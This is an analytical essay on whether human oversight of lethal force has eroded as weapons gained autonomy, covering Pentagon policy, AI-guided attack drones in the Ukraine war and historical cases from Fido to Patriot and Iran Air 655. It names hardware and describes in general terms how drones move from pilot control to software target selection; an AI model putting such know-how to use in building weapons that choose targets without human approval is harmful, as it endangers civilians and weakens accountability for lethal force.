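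Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, which also cites the company's chief executive as saying in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The directive's review requirement may have encouraged that restraint. It is equally possible that requiring approval keeps the drone exempt from review while its software retains the ability to attack without approval, as the Brimstone missile retained its radar-only mode during the war in Afghanistan.

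Even a strict review needs people to carry it out. The 2023 text requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had three of its ten posts filled in February. The directive also requires DOT&E to judge whether autonomous weapons have met testing standards, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

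## Attack drones in the war in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine constantly lose radio contact because both armies jam each other's signals, a situation covered by the rule that the Pentagon deleted in 2023. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, engineers on both sides have responded by moving parts of the attack from the pilot to software on the drone. Small drones made much the same shift in about four years that took the US Navy 36, from Fido, whose crew had just seen the submarine they wanted to hit, to CAPTOR, which waited for any submarine that matched its target profile.

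### A pilot who flies the drone to impact

Many of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are essentially racing quadcopters with a warhead. A camera in the nose sends live video to the pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers by radio. The pilot chooses which vehicle to attack, watches it throughout the approach, decides when the drone hits and can turn it away in the last second. Few crews of older homing weapons had that much control, so the FPV drone is good evidence for the view that guided weapons can give people more control over the use of force.

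All of that control depends on the radio link. A drone that dives behind a house or a hill can lose its signal, and troops put jammers next to what they most want to protect. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds of flight, when the pilot needs it most. Pilots are also in danger because they have to work within range of the front. Kramer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that they have become prime targets.

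Some crews instead fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't affect the cable, but it limits the drone's range, and a person still has to fly the drone.

### Last-mile guidance

Last-mile guidance leaves the pilot in charge until the final approach. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. Software stores an image of the marked area, finds it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If the drone then loses its link to the pilot, it keeps steering towards the target. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), a Ukrainian research group and a technology news site, explain that the drone can therefore reach a target, even a moving one, when nearby jammers or hills block the signal. The software needs no more computing power than a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card.

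This is a new form of lock-on before launch. The pilot has already chosen the object to hit and judged that it is the target, but may lose the power to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that run and a child then walks up to the vehicle, nobody can stop the attack. But a pilot without the software would also have lost control at that moment, and the drone would have crashed nearby.

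The figures usually quoted for the gain come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, which puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for drones that need constant manual control and about 70 to 80 percent for drones that can guide themselves. On average, a crew needs between six and seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent. These round ranges look like estimates by the people who fly and build the drones, and the true gain must vary a lot with jamming. Even half that improvement would still explain why both armies wanted the software.

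As with Brimstone in Libya, these rates don't measure how often the pilot had marked the right object.

Ukraine's strike on Russian military aircraft in June 2025 shows how close last-mile guidance can be to letting software choose the target. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's account that drones that lost their signal used AI to find and strike their targets. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of target. If a pilot had already marked a particular aircraft before the signal failed, this was last-mile guidance; otherwise, the software picked the aircraft. The difference hardly mattered on an airfield full of bombers, which may be why few people asked about it.

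### Software that finds the target first

A tracker follows whatever the pilot marks without identifying it. Developers train recognition software on thousands of pictures until it can label objects in new ones. On a drone, the software draws a box around anything it classifies as, for example, a tank, and the pilot then accepts or ignores the box.

This helps because the pilot's video is often poor and the pilot has little time to study it. In 2025, WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, reported that software from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law could distinguish between a truck, a decoy and a tank. In October 2026, a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it, while the pilot might not see it at all.

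The soldier meant this as praise, but it also describes a weak check on targeting. A pilot who can't make out the target from a kilometre away can't confirm what it is. The pilot can still refuse, and can look again before committing because the picture improves as the drone gets closer, but a pilot who expects the link to fail has a reason not to wait.

*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, quotes University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins calling the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He goes further than Bode, who doubts that an operator's approval guarantees much. Hoskins's claim goes too far for a pilot who is watching the target on screen as the drone closes in, but it fits better where software proposes many targets in a row. Molfar and AIN cite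 June 2025 work by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, who argue that faster proposals leave less time to check each one.

The highest success rate in circulation is for AI-assisted interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air. In a caption to a photograph from May 2026, UNITED24 Media puts the rate "as high as 95%" and adds that interceptors account for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills. The 95 percent figure is the best reported result, and the caption doesn't give the number of flights. Interceptors also have the easiest recognition problem, because their targets fly against an empty sky. Those targets carry no people, so a mistake does little harm unless the object is a crewed aircraft. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well the same software would work in a street.

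Ukraine's defence AI chief wants software to propose more than single targets. He told Reuters that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" will gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). On that view, people will increasingly choose from a list of options that software proposes.

### Drones that choose within an area

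Removing the need for the pilot's approval is a small step. Molfar and AIN write that it requires no new hardware or software, because existing components can already search an area, classify what they find and attack it. They name the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a ready-made module for robots and cameras, as suitable for recognition. An army can therefore remove the pilot's approval without buying a different drone.

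Target recognition lets drones attack moving targets at longer range. Without it, a drone far behind the front can attack only stationary targets at coordinates entered before launch, unless it is connected by satellite internet or a chain of radio relays. A drone that recognises lorries can hunt for moving ones without such a connection. It also has no link for the enemy to jam and no pilot near the front for them to kill.

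The table shows who makes each decision. People still choose the class of target throughout.

| | Which object | Whether it is truly the target | When to strike | Whether to call it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot flies to impact | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, while the link holds |
| Last-mile guidance | Pilot | Pilot, when marking it | Pilot, to within seconds | Pilot, while the link holds |
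| Software proposes | Pilot, from what the software has found | Software first, then the pilot | Pilot | Pilot, while the link holds |
| Drone chooses within an area | Software | Software | Whenever something matches | Nobody, if there is no link |

The weapon in the bottom row is similar to the Harpy, but has a camera instead of an anti-radar seeker. A lorry's shape is a much less reliable sign of a military target than a radar's signal.

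Russia's V2U drone probably belongs in that row. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer strong enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need. V2Us kept flying where there was no usable signal, picked targets independently and moved in groups. They carry visual markings, apparently so that each drone can track the others by camera instead of radio.

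CSIS adds that Russia kept using and changing the V2U despite civilian casualties. It bases this on open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The parts missing from the drone are good evidence that nobody was steering it, but weaker evidence of how it picked a target, since a drone with no link might also be flying to a fixed point. The other evidence on targeting is reports of the drone's behaviour, most of which come from people the drones were attacking.

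Other claims deserve more caution. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone*, Vladyslav Klochkov, a major general in the Ukrainian army, describes another Russian drone, the MS001, as a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". That drone also carries the Nvidia module, which shows what software it could run, but generals at war often claim more than a drone's hardware can support.

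### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented attack of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. A Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew toward a gas station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts who spoke to Kramer, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular gas station. On the way, it stayed on course without satellite navigation by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the station, recognition software was supposed to find a type of object its developers had trained it to recognize, most likely a propane tank, and steer the drone into it.

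So people chose the site and the kind of target, and left the software to find an individual tank, check that it matched, and time the final dive. That choice was narrow by the standards of this history, since the drone had only one forecourt to search, whereas a LOCAAS would have searched 62 square miles.

The drone never reached a tank because, according to the exiled Russian investigative outlet The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station. The three deaths therefore show that the software steered badly, not that it mistook a person or a house for its target. A drone flying blind to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall, but a pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the wall in time.

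The attack would have been harmful even with better steering. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up a propane tank at a gas station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Whoever picked the gas station had accepted the danger to the people there before any software ran. People made the worst decision in this attack, and requiring approval for the final target would have left that decision with the same people.

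### How strong the evidence is

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains why the investigators believe the drones had no pilot. Some of the findings are stronger evidence than others.

| Finding | What it supports | What else would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates |
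| An Nvidia Jetson Orin module | Enough computing power to recognise objects | Navigation by camera only |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Navigation without satellites | A fixed aim point at the end of the route |
| Code for recognising kinds of object, such as propane tanks | The software was to select the target | Very little, if officials described the code correctly |

The code distinguishes this drone from a small cruise missile. Molfar and AIN point out that American Tomahawks were already matching terrain pictures in the 1980s, and nobody thought this meant the missiles chose their own targets. Ukrainian officials said they could read the drone's code because the module wasn't encrypted, but readers can't check their description of it.

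The whole account comes from Ukrainian investigators, officers and experts, as reported by the *New York Times*. Ukraine gains from showing Russian weapons at their most alarming. "In a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie," the city's air defence commander told Kramer. But parts of the story have outside support. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza also reports that Ukraine had found drones with the same setup, a camera and computer but no antenna, before July.

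Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer less dramatically, as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is consistent with everything the officials reported and is probably better. The drone carried out an instruction that left it a choice because people had written it in general terms.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That seems to conflict with her institute's statement that the V2U had already caused civilian casualties. The two statements are consistent if the earlier casualties were wounded rather than killed, or if nobody had documented deaths well enough to tie them to the targeting system. Russian air strikes have killed thousands of civilians in the war, and investigators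 rarely get an unencrypted computer to examine, so there may have been earlier cases that nobody documented.

### Who accepted the Molniya

Developers could build a drone like the Molniya without going through anything like the Pentagon's senior review. CSIS traces the drone to civilian engineers and volunteers working at what it calls the "garage" level. After it proved effective at the front, the Russian state paid for standard designs and mass production. Developers could later change its role with new software and small changes to the airframe.

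The computer was as easy to get as the airframe. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says that it doesn't sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported on 12 August 2026 that it had found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The module's markings dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. A unit can put a Jetson in a Molniya without anyone above it noticing, whereas a budget committee at least had to look at a self-targeting weapon when it was a Tomahawk costing millions.

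### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test in which Ukrainian forces sent out autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to its source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions near Bakhmut in about mid-2024, with no video or control link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in a passage that UNITED24 Media quotes. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

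If that is accurate, the target profile was as broad as possible, whereas a Harpy attacks only radars. The only protection for a civilian, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender was the planners' belief that none of them would be in the area. The same method made Fido and CAPTOR acceptable, but those weapons were used in deep water rather than on land near a ruined city. Few civilians would have been there in 2024, but nobody can rule out that a soldier would try to surrender.

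UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence of the killings. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says a manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but that manufacturer is Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it is unlikely to. That article places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and says the drones cut their own link when switched to a "Terminator mode", whereas UNITED24 Media describes drones programmed before launch. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the claim, since he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that for now need a person only at the last step.

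Inspecting the ground afterwards could show what was hit, but not whether the software had recognised a soldier or flown at something warm beside him. With no video or operator's log, there was nothing else to check. Small Wars Journal argues more generally that such drones leave investigators little evidence, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is an exception only because someone failed to encrypt a module.

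Ten drones hit two soldiers and one truck, so at most three of the ten succeeded. That is well below the success rate quoted for last-mile guidance, though the drones may have found little to attack. No better figure is available for drones that choose targets within an area.

### What each side does and says by late 2026

The steps didn't happen in a neat order. The Bakhmut test, if it happened, came before last-mile guidance was common. In March 2025, GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* cited an expert who said that some autonomous functions were in use at the front, but no fully autonomous systems. That summer, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. By August 2026, according to Meduza, machine vision was in use at scale, but only for locking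 onto targets that an operator had chosen. Both armies could probably have let drones choose their own targets well before they wanted to, and it is not clear what held them back. The obvious possibility is that the drones weren't reliable enough, since a commander with 20 drones and a good pilot has little reason to trust a drone that attacks whatever it finds.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rule seems to have little other policy supporting it. Small Wars Journal describes the rule instead as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw last-mile guidance, which Ukraine uses openly, so UNITED24 Media's version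 is more likely to be right. At the UN, Ukraine has supported resolutions that stress the role of people in the use of force.

It is harder to tell what people still decide in practice. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* ("Ukraine tests AI-based drones") described drones that find, follow and destroy a target by themselves. Ukrainian soldiers said that people still make the decision to attack. Radio Svoboda ran its report that month under a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". The soldiers' statement and the headline can both be true if a person approves the attack and the drone does everything else, or if "the decision to attack" means the decision to launch. In that second sense, a Pentagon official could say that a human is always in the loop.

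Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reports. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The ministry bans fully autonomous operation but may see no contradiction in testing it, since armies usually test what they don't yet permit. But unlike a test on a range, which endangers nobody outside it, a test in Crimea is an attack, as was the one near Bakhmut.

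Russian officials have made fewer promises. In April 2025, President Putin called for building domestically produced, "protected" AI into automated command systems. CSIS describes a deliberately soft approach to regulating AI, in which experiments come before laws, combined with tighter central control over the state's own use of AI. Small Wars Journal notes that Russia is among the powers resisting new binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN. None of these positions commits Russia to having a person approve each target.

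Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Russia has since used related technology against Kyiv, where drones with autonomous guidance struck on 2 December, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight within 48 hours, although such drones do better at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using cities to test and tune its camera guidance, and learns the results from videos that residents post. Daylight helps the cameras, and Luzghin thinks Russia also chose it to frighten people. In this case, "autonomous guidance" could mean that the drones navigated by camera to fixed points, and the reports don't establish that any of them chose a target.

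### Is a drone that looks before it strikes safer?

Some experts think armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. Kramer reports their argument that an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera and recognition software can make a decision first, though sometimes the wrong one.

Target-recognition software can prevent a mistaken strike without taking a decision away from an operator. Suppose a crew sends a drone to the coordinates where a military lorry was parked an hour ago, and no operator is available when it arrives. The lorry has left and a bus has stopped in its place. A drone that can't detect what is at the coordinates hits the bus, while one programmed to strike only a military lorry finds none and crashes in a field, sparing the passengers.

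The benefit depends on keeping the drone at that point. If the blind drone's warhead is dangerous within 20 metres, it threatens only people inside that circle. If the drone that looks may search within a kilometre when the lorry is gone, it could hit someone in an area 2,500 times as large. It will pass over most people there without attacking, but the safety of passengers on a bus three streets away now also depends on the software.

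It also depends on what the software does with what it detects. Developers can train it to recognise people, and can then program it either to break off when it detects a person or to attack them. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the camera at Bakhmut was used only to find more targets. At Zaporizhzhia it was used to find propane tanks, and nothing in the officials' description suggests that people standing beside one would have stopped the attack. Both attacks would have met a requirement to install AI.

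Rights groups and the Red Cross reply that such weapons leave a machine to interpret the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians. In fact, the software only matches images to categories, which include "military truck" but not "truck whose driver is trying to surrender". This strengthens their objection, because better image matching wouldn't supply the judgement needed to apply the law. The objection is weaker against a drone that can only refuse a target a person has already chosen, and the two sides would probably disagree less about such a weapon.

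Molfar and AIN observe that even if the algorithms in cheap drones are wrong 25 percent of the time, using many drones makes up for the errors. Whether that is true depends on what "wrong" means. The table assumes that each drone independently has a 75 percent chance of finding the right target and otherwise hits something else.

| Drones sent | Chance that at least one hits the right target | Chance that at least one hits something else | Wrong objects hit, on average |
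| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 68% | 1 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 94% | 2.5 |

An attacker can ignore harmless misses and send more drones. But if the drones are hitting the wrong objects, each extra one adds to the unintended damage, and after the fourth it adds almost nothing to the chance of success. Drones of the same model also run the same software and tend to make the same mistake, so ten of them may well attack the same bus.

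## Did oversight erode? The cases compared

The table compares an early weapon with a later one in each line of weapons. An arrow means that a decision passed from one holder to another, and a cell without an arrow means that the holder stayed the same.

| Weapons compared | Class of target | Which individual object | Whether it is truly the target | When to strike | Whether to call it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
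| Torpedoes: Fido (1943), CAPTOR (1979) | People | Crew and torpedo → mine | Crew → mine | Crew → mine | Nobody |
| Anti-ship weapons: Bat (1945), TASM (1982) | People | Operator → missile | Operator → missile | Operator → missile | Nobody |
| Anti-radar missiles: Shrike (1966), HARM (1983) fired at a silent site | People | Pilot → missile | Pilot → missile | Pilot → missile | Nobody |
| Loitering munitions: Harpy (1980s), Harop (about 2009) | People | Munition → operator | Munition → operator | Munition → operator | Nobody → operator |
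| Patriot: semi-automatic mode (1984), automatic mode (1991) | People | Operator → computer | Computer and operator → computer | Operator → computer | Operator |
| Anti-armour weapons: an unguided bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon | People | Aircrew → skeet | Aircrew → skeet | Aircrew, to within seconds | Nobody |
| Attack drones: one that a pilot flies to impact, one that searches an area | People | Pilot → software | Pilot → software | Pilot → software | Pilot → nobody |

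In six of the seven lines, the weapon took over both choosing the object to attack and checking that choice. In five, it also took over the timing. Drones were the only line in which people lost the power to call off an attack, because most of the older weapons never gave them that power.

The table shows how far the decisions have moved, but not how often they move that far. Most HARM crews fire at a radar they have detected, and the machine vision widely used on drones in August 2026 locked only onto targets an operator had chosen. With Brimstone, which is not in the table, the decision moved from the missile's software back to a person, as it did with the Harop.

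### Why people gave the decisions up

In nearly every case, a person either could not reach the weapon or could not keep up with the attack. Water, the horizon, radio silence and jamming cut crews off from their weapons. Ballistic missiles came too fast for Patriot crews, and NATO planners expected more tanks than aircrews could aim at.

Homing weapons also created some of this pressure by giving navies a reason to buy defences that find and fire on targets automatically. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how navies reacted after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. The US Navy developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire on it in automatic mode. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty countries. Several defensive guns and missiles of this type take only about six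 seconds from detection to firing.

Most of the weapons also began in settings with few wrong targets, such as deep water or a plain full of Soviet tanks. Militaries later relaxed those limits in several cases. TASM searched far more sea than the Harpoon, Patriot was used in a war where many friendly aircraft were flying, and the Saudi-led coalition dropped the Sensor Fuzed Weapon near homes. HARM is an exception, because later versions added zones where the missile may not strike.

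The people who accepted the change had little in common. Naval officers approved Fido in wartime secrecy, TASM went through years of public budgets, and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in workshops.

### Meaningful human control

Whether oversight eroded depends on what counts as oversight. The most common standard in the international debate is "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced in 2013 by the group Article 36, which deliberately left its meaning open for governments to negotiate. At a minimum, it means that no machine should apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button because a computer recommends it isn't enough.

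The phrase spread well beyond campaigners. *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, recommends it as an additional legal standard. *Magnifying human confusion*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, criticizes the concept but reports that it was still the preferred term at a conference in Vienna that drew people from more than 140 countries.

Bode and Watts draw three elements of such control from later work by SIPRI, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots:

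- technical limits, such as which types of target the weapon accepts
- conditions of use, such as where and for how long it may operate
- human decision-making, which requires a person who understands the weapon and can deactivate it

The weapons in the table differ widely on these. Fido could be used only under tight conditions, but its crew could do nothing after the drop. Patriot crews in 2003 could veto or abort any shot, but their batteries sat under some of the busiest airspace in the world.

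The cases only weakly support Bode and Watts's view that human decision-making matters most. Restrictions on where the weapons were used kept CAPTOR away from ships and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon away from civilians in Iraq, while human approval did not save the Tornado. But such restrictions protect people only until a commander uses the weapon somewhere else, and then an operator who can question the computer may be the only safeguard left.

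### An unspoken norm

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, and examined four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that computers took over more of the tracking and target selection with successive upgrades, until the operator was left monitoring the system, with a few seconds to object and too little information to know when to. Militaries came to treat this role as normal without discussing it, and so a norm arose that a human veto is enough control. Bode and Watts fear that this norm will undercut any treaty that demands more.

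*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) argues that such norms, meaning standards of appropriate behaviour, can grow out of repeated practice, without a treaty and before any public debate. Its example is the armed drone, which made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states although the law had not changed. Governments have usually regulated weapons only after using them, as with submarines and chemical weapons. Blinding lasers are a rare exception, banned before they were used.

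Some of the record fits this account closely. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says a working group studied the Pentagon's past practice before the 2012 directive. The directive's exemptions cover nearly everything US forces already had. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control.

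But a simpler explanation is that any navy facing missiles that arrive within seconds will automate its guns, whether or not a norm exists. One way to distinguish this from Bode and Watts's explanation is to look at what a force does once the pressure has gone. The US Army kept Patriot in automatic mode in 2003, when Iraq was firing few missiles, which supports Bode and Watts. The RAF stopped using Brimstone's self-targeting mode when it no longer faced columns of tanks, which counts against them.

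The treaty on cluster munitions doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Diplomats wrote a requirement for self-targeting into law after a long debate, but hardly anyone discussed what it meant for human control.

The failures that Bode and Watts examine are weaker evidence than their catalogue. Besides Patriot and the American Aegis system, they cover two Russian-made systems. In July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. The launcher seems to have operated without its usual command vehicle and large radar. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176. Commanders had warned of incoming cruise missiles, and the crew, who could not reach headquarters, had about ten seconds to decide.

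| System | Deaths | Who or what fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis, 1988 | 290 | The captain gave the order |
| Buk, 2014 | 298 | Unknown mode |
| Tor-M1, 2020 | 176 | Probably the crew, in manual mode |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | 2 | The crew, in an unpublished mode |
| Patriot, 2003 (F/A-18) | 1 | The computer by one account, the command centre by another |

So there is good evidence that an automatic launch caused only one of the 767 deaths, and that evidence is disputed. Bode and Watts would answer that a person who fires relying on a computer's output isn't really deciding. That objection is fair for Patriot. But the Buk and Tor crews seem to have had too little help from machines, since neither had a proper picture of civilian air traffic.

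### Iran Air 655

Both sides of the argument use the Aegis case. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, whose captain had held his fire. The Navy had since given its captains more freedom to shoot first. About seven minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

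The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the errors from the ship's data tapes. An operator queried the airliner's IFF and received a military code. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the equipment kept receiving signals from the same spot unless someone moved it by hand. The operator labelled the contact an F-14 fighter. Later, another operator reported that it was descending toward the ship, when it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the display in front of him, and the large screens in the command centre could not show altitude live. Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

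The investigators concluded that Aegis had collected accurate data. They suspected that stress had made the operator see what he expected to see. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the result as human error rather than machine failure.

Bode and Watts add that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number without Rogers knowing, and that the old number then belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending plane, which could explain the false report at least as well as stress does.

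The frigate USS *Sides* received the same radar data, and its captain decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The *Sides* had no Aegis, but it also wasn't one of the two ships fighting the gunboats, so we can learn little about the technology from the comparison.

Work, the former deputy defence secretary, blames overloaded commanders and thinks that better software for combining data might have prevented the shootdown. The investigation's findings support him on the overload. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also recommended better displays, including a way to show whether a contact was climbing or descending. But such software helps a person decide, and nothing in the case suggests that Aegis, which could not identify types of aircraft, would have decided better by itself. Crowe wrote that without the F-14 label the airliner would have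 remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Iran Air 655 is poor evidence that oversight eroded, because no targeting decision moved from a person to a machine. It is much better evidence that human decisions can be a weak safeguard when the person has only a minute to decide and is relying on the wrong altitude.

### Eight decades of use

Work makes the fullest case that nothing important was lost. He argues that American forces have used weapons with autonomous functions safely for eight decades, always in attacks that a person started, and that these weapons made war far more accurate.

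The early bomber crew had much less control over which objects it hit than the table implies. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their target. If misses follow a bell curve, a force with that accuracy needs (3,300 / 100)², or 1,089, bombs for an even chance of landing one within 100 feet. Nearly all of those bombs would hit things that nobody had chosen. With a typical miss of 30 feet, a single bomb is nearly certain to land within 100 feet.

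This is a strong argument for guidance, but it does little to justify letting a weapon choose its target. Most modern guided bombs steer to a laser spot or coordinates that a person picks.

The eight decades also provide less experience with autonomous weapons than they seem to. Of the weapons that Work himself calls autonomous, CAPTOR was built for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened, no one fired TASM in combat, and LOCAAS never entered service. The remaining experience comes from air defence systems under human supervision, and Work describes Patriot's automatic mode without mentioning the shootdowns of 2003.

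Work also proposes a test for human judgment. A weapon passes if it selects its target in a sequence that a person deliberately began in order to carry out a lawful attack. Almost all the weapons in this history, from Fido to the quadcopters reportedly sent out near Bakhmut, would pass if their commanders believed the attack was lawful, so the test can't show whether control has shrunk.

Another, more demanding principle of his is that whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians there. Bode and Watts similarly say that an operator should understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and be able to question the result. They and Work disagree mainly about when this knowledge is needed, which Work puts before launch and Bode and Watts put at the moment the system picks a target. The Patriot crews of 2003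 did not meet either standard.

Work's objection to constant supervision is partly convincing. A person would have only seconds to approve each skeet from a Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and one bomb would need 40 people. He warns that if constant supervision were required, commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which would harm more civilians. But Harop and the laser-guided Brimstone need only one person for each attack, so commanders often have options besides unsupervised weapons and unguided ones.

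### The figure from Afghanistan

Work writes that mistaken identity caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. His source is a study by the analyst Larry Lewis for CNA (2018), an American research organisation. CNA also attributes about half of the casualties to mistaken identity, but says only that the errors "often involved human judgment". In a footnote, Work instead gives the figure as half of the *incidents*, from more than 1,000 that Lewis analysed. The share of incidents can differ a good deal from the share of casualties, because one mistaken air strike may kill more people than many shootings at checkpoints.

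The examples show that people make terrible mistakes. In 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four.

But people made nearly all the decisions to fire in Afghanistan, so they would have made nearly all the mistakes however skilled they were. To show that machines do better, Work would need the error rate of self-targeting weapons in similar conditions. CNA recommends that comparison, but apparently nobody has published it.

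### Control before the launch

Another objection to the claim that oversight eroded is that the operator never had all the control. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how NATO chooses targets. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, and a commander turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse, check and rank individual targets before anyone matches a weapon to them. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. She argues that autonomous technology could reduce human control over this process, but could also increase it by giving people a better understanding of the situation.

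CNA's account of Afghanistan supports her. From 2009, international forces there studied normal civilian life before an operation and planned alternatives to heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions, because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

Ekelhof's point fits a planned strike on a known building much better than it fits most of the cases here. Nobody had studied in advance the U-boat that a Fido crew happened to find, or the ship that a TASM would find at the end of its search. For such targets, planners can specify only a class, an area and a time.

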